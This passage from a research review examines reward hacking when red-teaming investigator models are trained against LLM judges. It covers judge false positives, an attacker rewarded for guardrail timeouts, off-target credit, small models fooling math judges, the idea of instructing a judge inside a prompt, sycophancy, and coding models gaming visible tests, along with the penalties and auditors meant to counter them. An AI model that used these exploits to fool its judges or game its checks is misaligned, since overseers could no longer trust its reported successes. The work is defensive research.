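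Judge errors would do limited damage if their rates were the same for every prompt. A prompt's average reward is f + (r − f) × e, where e is the probability that the prompt elicits the behavior, r is the rate at which the judge correctly flags the behavior, and f is the rate at which it flags the behavior when it is absent. A prompt that works 1 percent of the time then averages 0.06, and one that works 10 percent of the time averages 0.135. The better prompt still gets a higher average reward, and the errors only add noise.

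The serious damage comes from prompts with an unusually high false-positive rate. Suppose a prompt never elicits the behavior, but the judge wrongly marks 40 percent of the responses as showing it. The prompt's average reward is 0.40, only slightly less than the 0.43 earned by a prompt that elicits the behavior 40 percent of the time and has the usual 5 percent error rate on its failures. Training moves the investigator toward whatever kind of response the judge handles worst, so an average error rate from a benchmark is a poor guide to how reliable the judge will be during training.

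### What judges get wrong

A common mistake for a judge is to count harmless background information as a success. Transluce rejected the graders from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two widely used jailbreak benchmarks, as training rewards for this reason in its September 2025 study. A judge checking for the misconception that people use only 10 percent of their brains would make the same mistake if it gave credit for an explanation of where the myth came from.

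A grader with this flaw may still be useful for a benchmark, where it scores a fixed set of responses and its errors affect competing methods in similar ways. When the grader supplies the reward, however, an investigator can score well by eliciting background information. The strict criteria that Burzyński and colleagues wrote address this error by giving no points for discussing the subject in general terms.

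Safety judges may also do much worse on the text that attacks produce than on ordinary text. A human audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that leading judges were, on average, no better than chance on such text. One attack tries variations of a prompt until one works, and the paper attributes some of its reported gains to judge errors. If a judge passes successes and failures equally often (r = f), rewarded attempts are no more likely to be real successes than attempts in general. The audit covered existing attacks, so it doesn't show how the same judges would fare against an investigator trained on their scores.

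Another error is giving credit for text unrelated to the goal. Beutel and colleagues' investigators earned much of their reward from a general classifier that flagged such text. A judge that is asked a specific question can make the same mistake, as Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, a study from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. In their made-up example, the goal is to get a chocolate-cake recipe. The target instead reveals someone's email address and phone number, and the judge records a success.

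When Liu and colleagues verified early results by hand in the same study, they found that the rewards could overstate the number of real breaches. The bank's language models sit behind guardrails, separate checks that screen requests and responses. Sometimes a guardrail was unavailable or failed and let text through, and the attempt counted as a success. In other cases, the target correctly refused but the judge still recorded a success. Liu and colleagues do not report how often these errors occurred. In principle, an investigator could learn to cause outages, for instance by writing prompts that make a guardrail time out.

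An investigator might also learn to flatter or instruct the judge, for example by stating in the prompt that the response meets every criterion. This is possible whenever the judge reads the prompt along with the response, as in the loop that Burzyński and colleagues describe. No published study appears to document an investigator learning to do this.

The evidence from other models is indirect and mixed. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) cites earlier work in which short strings flipped a judge's verdict. But when Wang trained small models to satisfy a judge of math answers, the answers that fooled the judge were fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026), adding opinions, appeals to authority and claims of safety to harmful responses rarely changed the judge's verdict. So far, responses that merely resemble what the judge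 is checking for are the better-documented danger.

### False wins at a bank

Liu and colleagues trained a 21-billion-parameter attacker model against guardrails for financial services, using a different scorer for each kind of goal. They studied two points at which the training system could reward a failed attempt.

In one task, the attacker receives a piece of personal information, such as a phone number, and must write a text that contains it in a form that a detector misses. The reward rises with the detector's confidence that the text is ordinary. The attacker can therefore earn a high reward without fooling the detector, by leaving the number out or changing a digit. The remedy is to check that the exact number it was given, not just any phone number, can be recovered from the text.

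The reward already withheld credit when a simple match failed to find the value. But this check can reject a valid disguise, such as the same characters in an unusual typeface, so Liu and colleagues compared three alternatives. One converts the text to an image, reads it with text-recognition software and looks for the value. The others are Opus 4.8, a general language model from Anthropic, and Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns only a decision and its probability. They tested the three checkers on 800 examples written by the attacker and 1,200 adapted from a public benchmark.

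| Checker | Attacker's examples: present values missed | Attacker's examples: absent values accepted | Public examples: present values missed | Public examples: absent values accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier language-model checker | 11.0% | 13.5% | – | – |
| Text recognition and matching | 19.0% | 5.0% | 8.3% | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| Jev | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |

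A judge rewards cheating when it accepts an absent value and discards a real success when it misses a present one. Jev and Opus were about equally accurate. If the attacker's examples were split evenly between present and absent values, the gap between them is about four cases out of 800. Jev was much faster, with a median of 0.18 seconds per check against 3.6 for Opus.

This half of the study is more convincing because researchers knew which value each text was supposed to contain and had labels, independent of any judge, for whether it did. Most behaviors that investigators look for have no such ground truth.

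The other half concerns the judge's verdict on the target's reply. Opus had scored replies during earlier training, and a low enough score for compliance with the bank's policy counted as a "break". Liu and colleagues picked out 274 breaks where Opus's written reasons suggested that it had found some other kind of bad behavior. One of the researchers compared each reply with the goal and its success criterion, and concluded that none of the 274 had achieved the goal.

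These cases show that a strong general model can give off-target credit even when it is given a specific goal. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose cases that looked suspicious. Only one person reviewed the cases, so there is also no way to measure how much the result depends on that person's judgment.

Given the bank's policy and the exchange, Jev rejected 223 of the 274 false breaks, or 81 percent. A judge that rejected everything would have scored 100 percent, so this figure means little without knowing how strict Jev is in general. In a separate comparison on recorded exchanges, Jev rejected about a third of the breaks that Opus credited. At that rate, it would have rejected about 92 of the 274, so it seems to distinguish many off-target cases from the rest.

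If both rates carried over to the opening example, adding Jev as a second check would cut the rewarded failures from 495 to 92 and the rewarded successes from 90 to 60. The share of rewards that go to real successes would rise from 15 to about 39 percent, so most rewards would still be wrong.

### Why agreement with a judge isn't correctness

Liu and colleagues also tried to replace Opus with Laya, a classifier with 421 million parameters that runs on the bank's own hardware. As released, Laya agreed with Opus on 52.7 percent of the test exchanges. After training on 48,538 exchanges that Opus had labeled, it agreed on 92.3 percent of 6,038 other exchanges.

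The improvement is real but smaller than it looks. Laya's reported precision and recall imply that Opus labeled about 21 percent of the test exchanges as breaks, so a program that always answered "no break" would have agreed with Opus about 79 percent of the time. Jev agreed with Opus on 80.3 percent of exchanges, but the same calculation implies that well over half of its exchanges were breaks. The two agreement figures can't be compared because the proportions of breaks are so different.

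More importantly, Laya learned from Opus's labels, including any that were wrong. If Opus mislabels 5 percent of exchanges, a perfect imitation agrees with it 100 percent of the time but is also wrong on 5 percent, and would repeat all 274 false breaks. A judge that corrected those errors would score lower on agreement. Liu and colleagues make this point, but they didn't test the trained version of Laya on the 274 cases.

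They also never used Jev or Laya as the reward in live training. All the exchanges came from earlier runs, in which the attacker hadn't trained against either model. An attacker rewarded by Laya would learn to exploit Laya's own errors, and a test on old exchanges can't show how many of those errors there are. Wang cites a study by Huang and colleagues (2026), which found that models in training still exploited more accurate checkers of math answers, especially fine-tuned ones. That is a reason for caution about Laya, even though the task was different.

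### How training changes what a judge misses

Lee and colleagues did use Jev in live training, but to train two chat models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to respond safely. The reward was 1 minus Jev's probability that the response was harmful. A model exploits this reward by writing harmful responses that Jev rates as safe, whereas an investigator would exploit Jev by eliciting harmless responses that it flags as harmful. The study is therefore indirect evidence about investigators, though it does show what happens to a judge's mistakes when a model is trained against it.

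In a test on human-labeled responses before training, Jev rated 30 of 267 harmful responses safe with at least 93 percent confidence, but it never rated a harmless response harmful with that much confidence. This is encouraging for investigator training, where confident false alarms would be the more damaging error. However, the harmless responses in the test were ordinary ones, whereas an investigator would search for harmless responses that Jev confidently flags. Jev also accepted 51 of the bank's 274 false breaks.

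During training, Lee and colleagues tracked how many responses to harmful prompts were harmful but confidently passed by the judge. Two models that had no influence on the reward, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, decided which responses were harmful. The table gives the results by reward. The middle column uses Qwen3Guard's labels unless it names gpt-oss-120b, and the last column is for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which started at 28.7 percent.

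| Reward | Harm that the judge confidently passed | HarmBench attack success afterwards, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | Fell in all 11 runs, significantly in 7 | 4.0% and 15.3% |
| Jev's yes-or-no verdict | Rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs | 16.3% and 16.7% |
| Probability from WildGuard, an open classifier | No clear change; gpt-oss-120b found a significant rise in one of two runs | 4.0% and 6.3% |

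When Jev's probability was the reward, training reduced the harm Jev detected more quickly than the harm it missed. In the main Llama run, harmful responses that Jev confidently passed fell from 1.48 to 0.54 percent of the responses to harmful prompts. But in most runs they became a larger share of the remaining harm. A researcher who looked only at that share might conclude that the model was evading the judge, even though missed harm was falling overall.

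The yes-or-no reward used the same judge and gave a worse result. A response to which Jev assigns a 49 percent probability of harm earns full reward, so the reward gives the model no incentive to make it safer. The yes-or-no reward also gave no learning signal in 92 percent of the groups of responses to harmful prompts, compared with 70 to 75 percent for the probability reward. The attack success rate on HarmBench still fell well below its starting point, so someone relying on that benchmark alone would have approved the yes-or-no reward.

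The same reasoning suggests a risk for investigators trained on a thresholded classifier, as in DialTree. A response that barely passes the threshold gets the same reward as a flagrant one, so the reward doesn't push the investigator from doubtful cases toward clear ones. But Lee and colleagues ran the yes-or-no version only on Llama, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with an investigator.

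Adding a second judge gave limited help because different judges make many of the same mistakes. Of the 30 harmful responses that Jev confidently passed before training, Llama-Guard-3 also missed 15 and WildGuard missed 16. If the errors of Jev and Llama-Guard-3 were independent, they would have shared about 3. After training, two people labeled 200 responses and, in their final labels, marked 10 of those Jev had confidently passed as harmful. GPT-4o mini, the backup judge in some runs, caught none of the 10. Two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, caught one each.

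Ten responses are a small sample, and the human labels are uncertain. The two annotators had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.21, and before settling on final labels, they didn't agree that any of the 10 was harmful. Only 13.3 percent of the responses that Qwen3Guard flagged and Jev confidently passed were harmful according to the final labels. The judges' shared blind spot may consist largely of borderline cases on which people also disagree.

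### Whether a stronger judge prevents exploitation

Math problems have known answers, so a researcher can count how often a judge is wrong at every stage of training. Wang used this to compare judges of different strength. He trained two Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to solve grade-school word problems. A judge was given the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, and the reward was based on the probability it gave that the final answer was right. Training ran for 150 to 250 updates of 64 solutions each, without a KL penalty.

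The judge accepted more and more solutions in every combination of model and judge where Wang logged its acceptance rate, but no combination improved the model's average accuracy on new problems by more than 4 percentage points. The table shows the results for the smaller model, which began at 33 percent accuracy. AUC is the chance that a judge scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the next two columns, Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80 percent of correct solutions at the start. The speed column gives the number of updates until the judge was accepting 30 percent of the wrong solutions it would originally have rejected.

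| Judge | AUC at the start | Wrong solutions accepted at the start | Wrong solutions accepted in updates 101–150 | Updates until 30% fooled | Model's accuracy at update 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 14 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 17 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 49 | 33% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.76 | 45% | 91% | 19 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 23 | 30% |
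| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | 13 | 2% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 17 | 21% |

Stronger judges did better, but none prevented exploitation. Even the best one ended up accepting nearly three times as many wrong solutions as at the start. Its error rate leveled off at a lower value than the others' within these runs, so it did more than delay the problem, though much longer training might still have exposed further weaknesses.

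A judge's size alone didn't reliably predict its final false-positive rate, which ranged from 47 to 89 percent among the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Across all 12 combinations of model and judge, judges with a higher starting AUC tended to be exploited less by the end (rank correlation −0.69). The correlation between AUC and how soon exploitation began was weaker, and its margin of error included zero.

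Wang also repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward. The larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judges explain its earlier lack of progress. The smaller model made no clear gain even with correct rewards, but its accuracy stayed at about 32 percent, so the weakest judges caused its fall to 2 or 9 percent.

A competing explanation is that a judge's reliability depends on how much more capable it is than the model it scores. If so, a small investigator would be safe to train against a much larger judge. Wang tested this with two pairs of model-judge combinations. In one pair, the smaller model faced a judge about 6 times its size, and the larger model faced one about 5 times its size. The smaller model fooled its judge 2.6 times sooner, even though that judge had the bigger relative advantage. The second pair showed a difference in the same direction. With only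 12 combinations and two to four runs of each, the data can't formally separate the two explanations, but they don't support relying on a small investigator to protect a mediocre judge.

The opening arithmetic assumes that the judge's error rate stays fixed, so the growth in false positives makes it look optimistic. If the rate rose from 5 to 47 percent while the true success rate stayed at 1 percent, the share of rewarded attempts that were real successes would fall from 15 to about 2 percent.

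An investigator may not exploit its judge as quickly as Wang's math models did, because those models wrote the text that the judge scored. An investigator writes only the prompt, so it must find one that leads the target to write something the judge scores incorrectly. Wang's models were also small, and the judges had to answer yes or no without reasoning first. These differences would not remove a judge's blind spots, but they could change how soon training finds them.

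### What a separate judge and human agreement show

Guo and colleagues, who train on a judge's score, argue that measuring success with GPT-4o, which played no part in the reward, limits the effect of reward hacking on their results. They also cite GPT-4o's agreement with human raters.

The separate judge's results are good evidence that the investigator learned to elicit the behavior, and not only to exploit the judge it was trained against. GPT-4o counted 1.5 percent of the conversations with Claude 4 Sonnet as successes before reinforcement learning and 71 percent afterwards. Its false-positive rate on the 200 conversations from before reinforcement learning was therefore at most 1.5 percent.

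Tricks that fool both judges could still explain part of the rise, since judges share many mistakes. Wang took wrong solutions that had fooled the Qwen judges and showed them to a Llama judge that had played no part in training. Solutions that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge hardly ever fooled the Llama judge, but those that had fooled the stronger Qwen judges did so more often. A separate judge may therefore be better at exposing the crude errors of a weak reward than at exposing subtle ones.

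The human agreement supports GPT-4o's ratings but is little evidence about the classifier that supplied the reward, whose error rate on the target's replies is unknown. That classifier may still have worked well enough because success was common from the start. About 40 percent of conversations earned a positive signal early in training, so many of the rewards would be correct even with a fairly high false-positive rate.

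A single kappa value, such as the 0.75 that Guo and colleagues report for 132 exchanges, also doesn't show whether a judge tends to score too high or too low. Suppose people and a judge sort 132 exchanges into successes and failures. They agree on 40 successes and 77 failures, the judge alone counts another 10 as successes, and people alone count another 5. Kappa is about 0.75, but 10 of the judge's 50 successes, or 20 percent, are false. If the judge alone counts 5 and people alone count 10, kappa is the same but the false share drops to 11 percent. Guo and colleagues used a five-point scale, so these numbers only illustrate the problem. Readers need to know how many of the responses that GPT-4o rated 5 a person would also have rated 5, which the overall kappa doesn't show.

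The 132 exchanges came from only 30 conversations, so they provide less independent information than exchanges from 132 separate conversations would. Agreement on one sample also can't show whether the judge became less reliable as training went on. To find out, people would have to rate responses from several stages of training, including many that the judge had rewarded.

Comparisons between methods are more trustworthy than absolute success rates. *Red-TTT* (2026) trains a separate attacker for each target behavior and compares it with an untrained attacker that makes the same number of attempts. When independent judges re-scored the responses, success rates fell for both attackers, but the trained one kept its lead on every target. The untrained attacker's rate also fell, so at least part of the drop reflects stricter judging rather than reward hacking.

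The lead is reassuring mainly about short training runs, because each attacker made only 120 attempts per behavior before starting afresh. Wang's smaller model needed between about 800 and 3,100 solutions to reach the 30 percent mark, depending on the judge, so 120 attempts may have been too few for an attacker to find its judge's weaknesses.

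## Which penalties and checks prevent reward hacking

Stopping each run after 120 attempts limits how far an attacker can exploit its judge, but it also limits what the attacker can learn. Researchers who train investigators for longer add penalties to the reward or give no reward for certain attempts. They usually combine several of these measures, so a successful run doesn't show which ones mattered. Runs that differ in only one measure provide better evidence, but few exist for investigators.

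### Penalties for unusual prompts

The KL penalty lowers the reward for prompts that the investigator has become more likely to write than a reference model, which is usually its own starting point:

penalized reward(x) = reward(x) − β × log [q(x) ÷ q_ref(x)]

Here q(x) is the investigator's probability of writing the prompt x, q_ref(x) is the reference model's, and β is the penalty's weight. The penalty is meant to keep the investigator from drifting into repetitive or unreadable text.

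The best possible investigator under this reward writes prompts in proportion to q_ref(x) × exp(reward(x) ÷ β), so a larger β penalizes unusual prompts more. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.02. At that value, one extra point of reward makes up for a prompt being e⁵⁰ (about 5 × 10²¹) times less likely under the reference model. *Jailbreak-R1* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used 0.01 in an early stage of training and 0.04 in the last. GRPO weakens the penalty further because it divides the reward by the group's standard deviation plus a constant δ. If the standard deviation is 0.2 and δ is 0.1, a β of 0.02 has the same effect as a β of 0.006 applied with the original reward.

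Weights this small do little to prevent an exploit written in ordinary language. A prompt that dictates the wanted text is fairly normal prose, so the investigator receives only a small penalty for moving toward it.

Larger penalty weights have a clearer effect on variety. When Perez and colleagues varied the weight, the weakest penalty produced the most repetitive questions. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) found that raising the weight made prompts more varied but significantly less effective.

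In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured exploitation directly, although they studied chat models trained on a learned model of human preferences, not investigators. One of their measures was sycophancy, the tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user disagrees. Reinforcement learning raised the sycophancy rate of Llama-3.1 8B from 34.1 to 67.6 percent. With a KL penalty, the rate reached only 53.8 percent, so the increase was about 40 percent smaller, but the model's helpfulness score was 9 points lower. A KL penalty might also have slowed the exploitation of the judges by Wang's math models, which were trained without one.

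The fluency penalty that Li and colleagues used, a multiple of the prompt's fluency cost −log p(x), is closely related to the KL penalty, because

KL divergence = average of [−log q_ref(x)] − average of [−log q(x)]

The first average is a fluency penalty and the second is the investigator's entropy, so a single KL weight controls both fluency and variety. Li and colleagues wanted to reward variety more, so for the web passages they weighted entropy at 0.6 and fluency at 0.1.

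That choice weakens the protection against gibberish. With these weights, the optimal investigator writes each prompt x with probability proportional to p(y | x)^(1/0.6) × p(x)^(1/6). In the earlier example of a sentence and a jumble of symbols, the sixth root shrinks the sentence's advantage from a factor of 10³⁰ to 10⁵, and there are vastly more possible jumbles than sentences.

In practice, training starts with a model that writes ordinary prompts and presumably stops far from this optimum. Li and colleagues note that starting from a pretrained language model already favors fluent text. They report no run without the fluency penalty, so the starting point could explain their readable prompts better than the penalty does. The closest test is in *BayesPrompt*, where adding the prior to a search from random tokens did not remove the gibberish, but that was not a training run.

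Two other versions of the idea date from 2024. Hong and colleagues added a gibberish penalty, which lowers the reward for unreadable prompts. In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming and Safety Tuning*, Lee, Kim and colleagues trained an attacker to write prompts in proportion to their reward, with a reference model's probability as a prior. Like a KL penalty, this produces a distribution that balances the judge's reward against how likely the reference model is to write the prompt. Liu and colleagues point out that methods of this kind largely treat the success signal as ground truth. Keeping prompts plausible does not prevent reward hacking when the judge is wrong about the response.

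### Rewards for variety

A KL penalty keeps an investigator near its starting point but gives it no reason to try anything new. Hong and colleagues made this criticism of earlier work and added two terms:

reward − KL penalty + Σ λᵢ × noveltyᵢ(x) − λ_E × log q(x)

Each novelty score uses a measure of text similarity to compare a prompt with earlier ones, and it falls as the investigator repeats itself. The last term is an entropy bonus, which is larger for prompts to which the investigator assigns lower probability. Both discourage the investigator from exploiting the reward by asking many variants of one successful question.

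Li and colleagues developed a more elaborate version, based on a method called Frank-Wolfe optimization. They train several investigators one after another, each starting from the supervised model. The first trains on the log-probability reward alone. Each later one trains on

log p(y | x) − λ × log q_earlier(x | y)

where q_earlier is the average of the investigators trained so far. If the earlier investigators would often write a prompt, it now earns less. The weight λ is the difference between the entropy weight and the fluency weight.

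The table applies this to the earlier ten-token string, with λ at 0.5 and made-up probabilities for the earlier investigators.

| Prompt | Log-probability of the string | Log-probability of the prompt under earlier investigators | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictates the string in familiar words | −0.10 | −10 | 4.90 |
| Describes a natural situation | −5.11 | −60 | 24.89 |
| Dictates the string in unusual words | −0.10 | −50 | 24.90 |

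With the penalty, the natural prompt gets a much higher reward than the familiar dictation, but the investigator can do just as well by dictating in new words, because the penalty compares wording rather than strategy. Gibberish also gets a high reward, because no earlier investigator would have written it.

The method has been most thoroughly examined on web passages, where the first investigator serves as a comparison without the penalty.

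| Investigator | Average log-probability | Best of several prompts | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| First (DPO alone) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Second | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
| Third | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Fourth | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| All four combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

The combined investigator draws equally on all four. Its typical prompt is worse than DPO's, but its best prompt is better because the four fail on different strings. It is therefore more useful than DPO only when a researcher can try several prompts and keep the best.

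The penalty also reduced copying here. The first investigator mostly repeated the target passage, the second tended to open with a list of facts, and the third wrote text that the passage would naturally follow. Li and colleagues measured how much the prompts repeated the target passage and found that this also differed between investigators.

On the harmful strings, entropy rose from 0.107 for DPO to 3.416 for the combined investigator, while the success rate barely changed (98.8 and 97.7 percent). But the printed prompts from every stage still dictate the string. The investigators found new ways to dictate it, which is consistent with the third row of the made-up example, so greater entropy is not evidence of less reward hacking.

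An overtrained investigator is a poor basis for the penalty used to train the next one. After 15 rounds of DPO, it may put nearly all of its probability on a few wordings, so a slight rewording counts as new and avoids the penalty. Li and colleagues instead used the model from the second round, because its strategy was similar to the later model's but its prompts were more varied.

Liu and colleagues limit repetition more simply, by removing near-duplicate prompts before each update so that ten copies of one attack don't count ten times. They acknowledge that a successful tactic can still crowd out others, and that a goal that earned reward by mistake may come up again.

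Rewarding variety can also make investigators meet the goal less often, because the easiest way to write something new is to change the subject. In Beutel and colleagues' second task, investigators trained to vary their attempts met the specified goal less often than those trained without that incentive. Results differed a lot between runs, so this evidence is only suggestive.

### Checks on the prompt

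A gate refuses credit to a prompt that breaks a rule, however well the response scores:

gated score = score if the prompt passes, and the lowest possible score if it fails

In its September 2025 study, Transluce had a judge reject any prompt that contained the answer or asked for fiction. Unlike the KL penalty or a novelty bonus, this check directly targets prompts that dictate the answer.

The gate has to be very accurate when honest successes are rare. Suppose 30 percent of an investigator's prompts dictate the answer and always get it, while 1 percent of the rest succeed honestly. If the gate catches 95 percent of the dictating prompts and never rejects an honest one, dictating prompts still receive about 68 percent of the rewards. The investigator also trains against the prompt judge, so any kind of dictation the judge misses will become more common. No published experiment seems to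 have trained the same investigator with and without the gate.

How the gate combines with the rest of the reward also matters. In Burzyński and colleagues' PRBO runs, a rejected prompt's reward still included the correction. With the original bound, a rejected prompt with a correction near zero could therefore score higher than an honest prompt that met some criteria but had a large negative correction. The combined version mostly avoids this because the target's own response sets a minimum for the honest prompt's reward.

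A second kind of gate checks whether the prompt still matches its goal. Guo, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 label about 7,000 pairs of goals and prompts, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier on the labels. During warm-up training, a prompt gets 1 point if the classifier finds it consistent with the goal, plus a bonus that depends on how different it is from the other consistent prompts in its group, while an inconsistent prompt gets nothing. Without this condition, the investigator could get the bonus for text unrelated to the goal.

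The target's responses enter the reward only in the last stage:

reward = 1 + variety bonus if the judge finds a success, and 0 otherwise

The classifier now affects only the bonus, so in this stage it gives an incentive to stay on the goal but does not strictly require it. A prompt that has drifted from its goal still earns 1 point if the judge marks it as a success, the same as an on-goal success that is the least original in its group.

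Guo, Shi and colleagues trained an investigator without the warm-up stage, and its prompts were slightly less varied. The warm-up by itself hadn't significantly raised the success rate. But the warm-up combines the goal check, the variety bonus and extra training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the check's effect. The researchers also don't report how often the investigator strayed from its goals with and without the check.

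### Refusing credit for invalid attempts

Some false successes come from technical failures rather than the wording of the prompt or the judgment of the response. At the bank where Liu and colleagues work, guardrail failures had inflated early results. Their training loop now gives an attempt zero reward if the target returns an empty response or the judge's output can't be parsed, and it excludes such attempts from the update.

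The second step matters because zero is also an informative score. Liu and colleagues use groups of 12 attempts. Suppose 11 of them draw the same weak response and earn 0.2 each, while the last one times out and gets 0. With δ at 0.1, the timed-out prompt gets an advantage of −1.18 and each of the others gets +0.11. The investigator would learn to repeat 11 equally poor prompts because of a network fault. Once the invalid attempt is removed, the rewards are all equal and the investigator correctly learns nothing from the group. Liu and colleagues also drop groups whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.001.

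These rules remove the incentive to cause an empty response or an unreadable verdict. They may not catch a guardrail that fails silently, because an attempt that gets an ordinary-looking response seems valid. Another safeguard caps the size of any advantage at 4, but it has no effect here because no member of a group of 12 can be more than about 3.3 standard deviations from the mean.

A third rule withholds credit when the attacker's text omits or changes the personal information it was supposed to disguise. For other investigators, the equivalent rule would require every element that must be present for the behavior to count as having occurred. The rule's reliability depends on how accurately a checker detects missing elements, and the error rates of the bank's checkers differed severalfold.

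For conversations with the target, the judge receives the goal and its success criterion, and a veto cancels any success that the judge attributes to an unrelated failure. This addresses credit for behavior unrelated to the goal, but the same model both makes the attribution and awards the credit. If it mistakes an unrelated disclosure for the goal, it is unlikely to apply the veto.

Liu and colleagues describe these rules as part of a working system and did not remove any of them to measure the effect on training. The veto needs such a test because a judge that applies it too freely would discard real successes. There is little need to test the rule that drops invalid attempts, since a timeout does not show whether the prompt works.

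### Several targets and several judges

An investigator that trains against one target can learn tricks that work only on that model. After extra training against Llama-2 7B, the *Jailbreak-R1* investigator's success rate rose by 3.8 percent on that model but fell by 4.3 percent on Llama-3 8B. Transluce considered a reward that combines several targets, which would lower the score for such tricks. A combined reward doesn't help when the judge misreads a response that all the targets tend to give.

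Using several judges addresses that error more directly. The researcher can average their scores or take the lowest. If one of three judges is fooled into giving a response 1 and the other two give it 0, the average is 0.33 and the minimum is 0. The average still rewards the investigator for the exploit, which matters when most attempts that don't exploit a judge receive no reward. The minimum removes that reward but also misses more real successes. If each of three judges independently recognizes 90 percent of them, all three recognize only 73 percent.

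Neither rule helps with errors that the judges share, and the earlier evidence from Jev and the open classifiers suggests they share many. Beigi and colleagues tested averaging across several independently trained reward models on chat models. For Llama-3.1 8B, this kept sycophancy to 49.8 percent, slightly lower than with the KL penalty. It prevented about half of the increase in sycophancy but lowered the helpfulness score by 12 points.

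### Held-out judges and human review

An investigator can't exploit a held-out judge, which plays no part in the reward, the way it can exploit the training judge. Measuring success with the held-out judge therefore reveals reward hacking, but to prevent it the researcher has to act on the result, for instance by stopping training when the training judge's score keeps rising and the held-out judge's score does not.

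The right time to stop training depends on the task. Beigi and colleagues tracked training reward and actual performance, which diverged late for sycophancy but much earlier for coding tasks, where performance collapsed once the model learned to exploit the tests. A check at the end of training would have caught both problems too late.

Li and colleagues selected the DPO round with the highest reward. This avoids rounds that have collapsed into gibberish, but it would also favor a round that scored well by exploiting the reward. Selecting with a held-out judge would be safer, but a different judge should then measure the final success rate, because the first would have influenced which round was selected.

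People can also review a random sample of rewarded attempts to estimate how common false successes are. The review at the bank could not provide this estimate because it covered only cases that already looked suspicious. If a reviewer reads 60 randomly chosen attempts and finds no false successes, the true share is probably below 5 percent, because a higher share would produce that result less than 5 percent of the time. The estimate applies only to the stage of training the sample came from, so each later stage needs a new sample.

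Review helps prevent reward hacking when researchers use the errors they find to fix the judge, as Chowdhury and colleagues did with their self-harm rubric. When rewording the judge's instructions can't make it reliable, Li and colleagues suggest giving it tools or access to databases. This could help with factual behaviors such as misconceptions, where the judge can look up the claim.

### Training a second model to find exploits

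Beigi and colleagues automate the search for a judge's weaknesses. Their method, adversarial reward auditing, begins with two models that train against each other while the reward model stays fixed. The Hacker writes responses that earn a high reward, and the Auditor learns to recognize which high-reward responses are exploits. The Hacker's own reward includes a term for avoiding detection:

Hacker's reward = reward(x, y) + λ × log A(x, y) − KL penalty

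Here A is the Auditor's estimated probability that the response is genuine. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations, not just its score. Among responses with very high rewards, genuine ones averaged 0.91 and exploits 0.89, too close to distinguish them by score. The Auditor gave the genuine ones an average probability of 0.89 and the exploits 0.21.

In the second stage, the Auditor stays fixed and scales the reward for ordinary training:

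gated reward = reward × A^γ

When γ is 2, a response with an A of 0.89 keeps 79 percent of its reward, and one with an A of 0.21 keeps 4 percent. Unlike a KL penalty, which applies to every departure from the reference model, the gate mostly affects suspicious responses. When γ was raised above 2 or 3, the gate also began to suppress genuine improvements.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1 8B. Writing long answers counts as exploitation here because the reward model favored them. Gaming means passing the visible tests in a coding task without solving the problem.

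| Training | Sycophancy | Average length in tokens | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Original reward | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The Auditor prevented over 90 percent of the increase in sycophancy and length and about 70 percent of the increase in gaming. Helpfulness was almost the same as with the original reward. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's responses helped less, which suggests that keeping the gate active helps more than the examples alone. Two other models showed the same pattern.

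Beigi and colleagues also varied how they chose training examples for the Auditor. Their method selects responses that the reward model scores above the human-preferred answer and whose activations don't point in the direction that usually separates good answers from bad ones. Treating randomly chosen responses as exploits instead lowered the Auditor's AUC from 0.82 to 0.58 and left sycophancy at 49.2 percent, so the choice of examples explains much of the benefit.

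This is the best-tested method of the group, but nobody appears to have used it to train an investigator. The Auditor requires access to the judge's activations, which rules out closed judges such as GPT-4o and Opus. Choosing its examples requires pairs of better and worse responses to the same prompt, which researchers seldom have for a rare behavior. The Auditor also transfers poorly between dissimilar tasks. In Llama-2 7B, an Auditor trained on sycophancy reduced gaming only from 61.3 to 48.2 percent, whereas one trained on gaming reduced it to 19.6 percent. An investigator that accepts any rubric might therefore need a new Auditor for each kind of behavior.

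### Evidence for each term

The ratings below concern how well each term prevents or exposes reward hacking when researchers train investigators.

| Term | Exploit addressed | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Repetitive or unreadable prompts | Moderate for repetition, from runs with different weights; partial protection in chat models, at a cost in helpfulness |
| Fluency or gibberish penalty | Gibberish | Weak; present in successful runs, with no clear test by removal |
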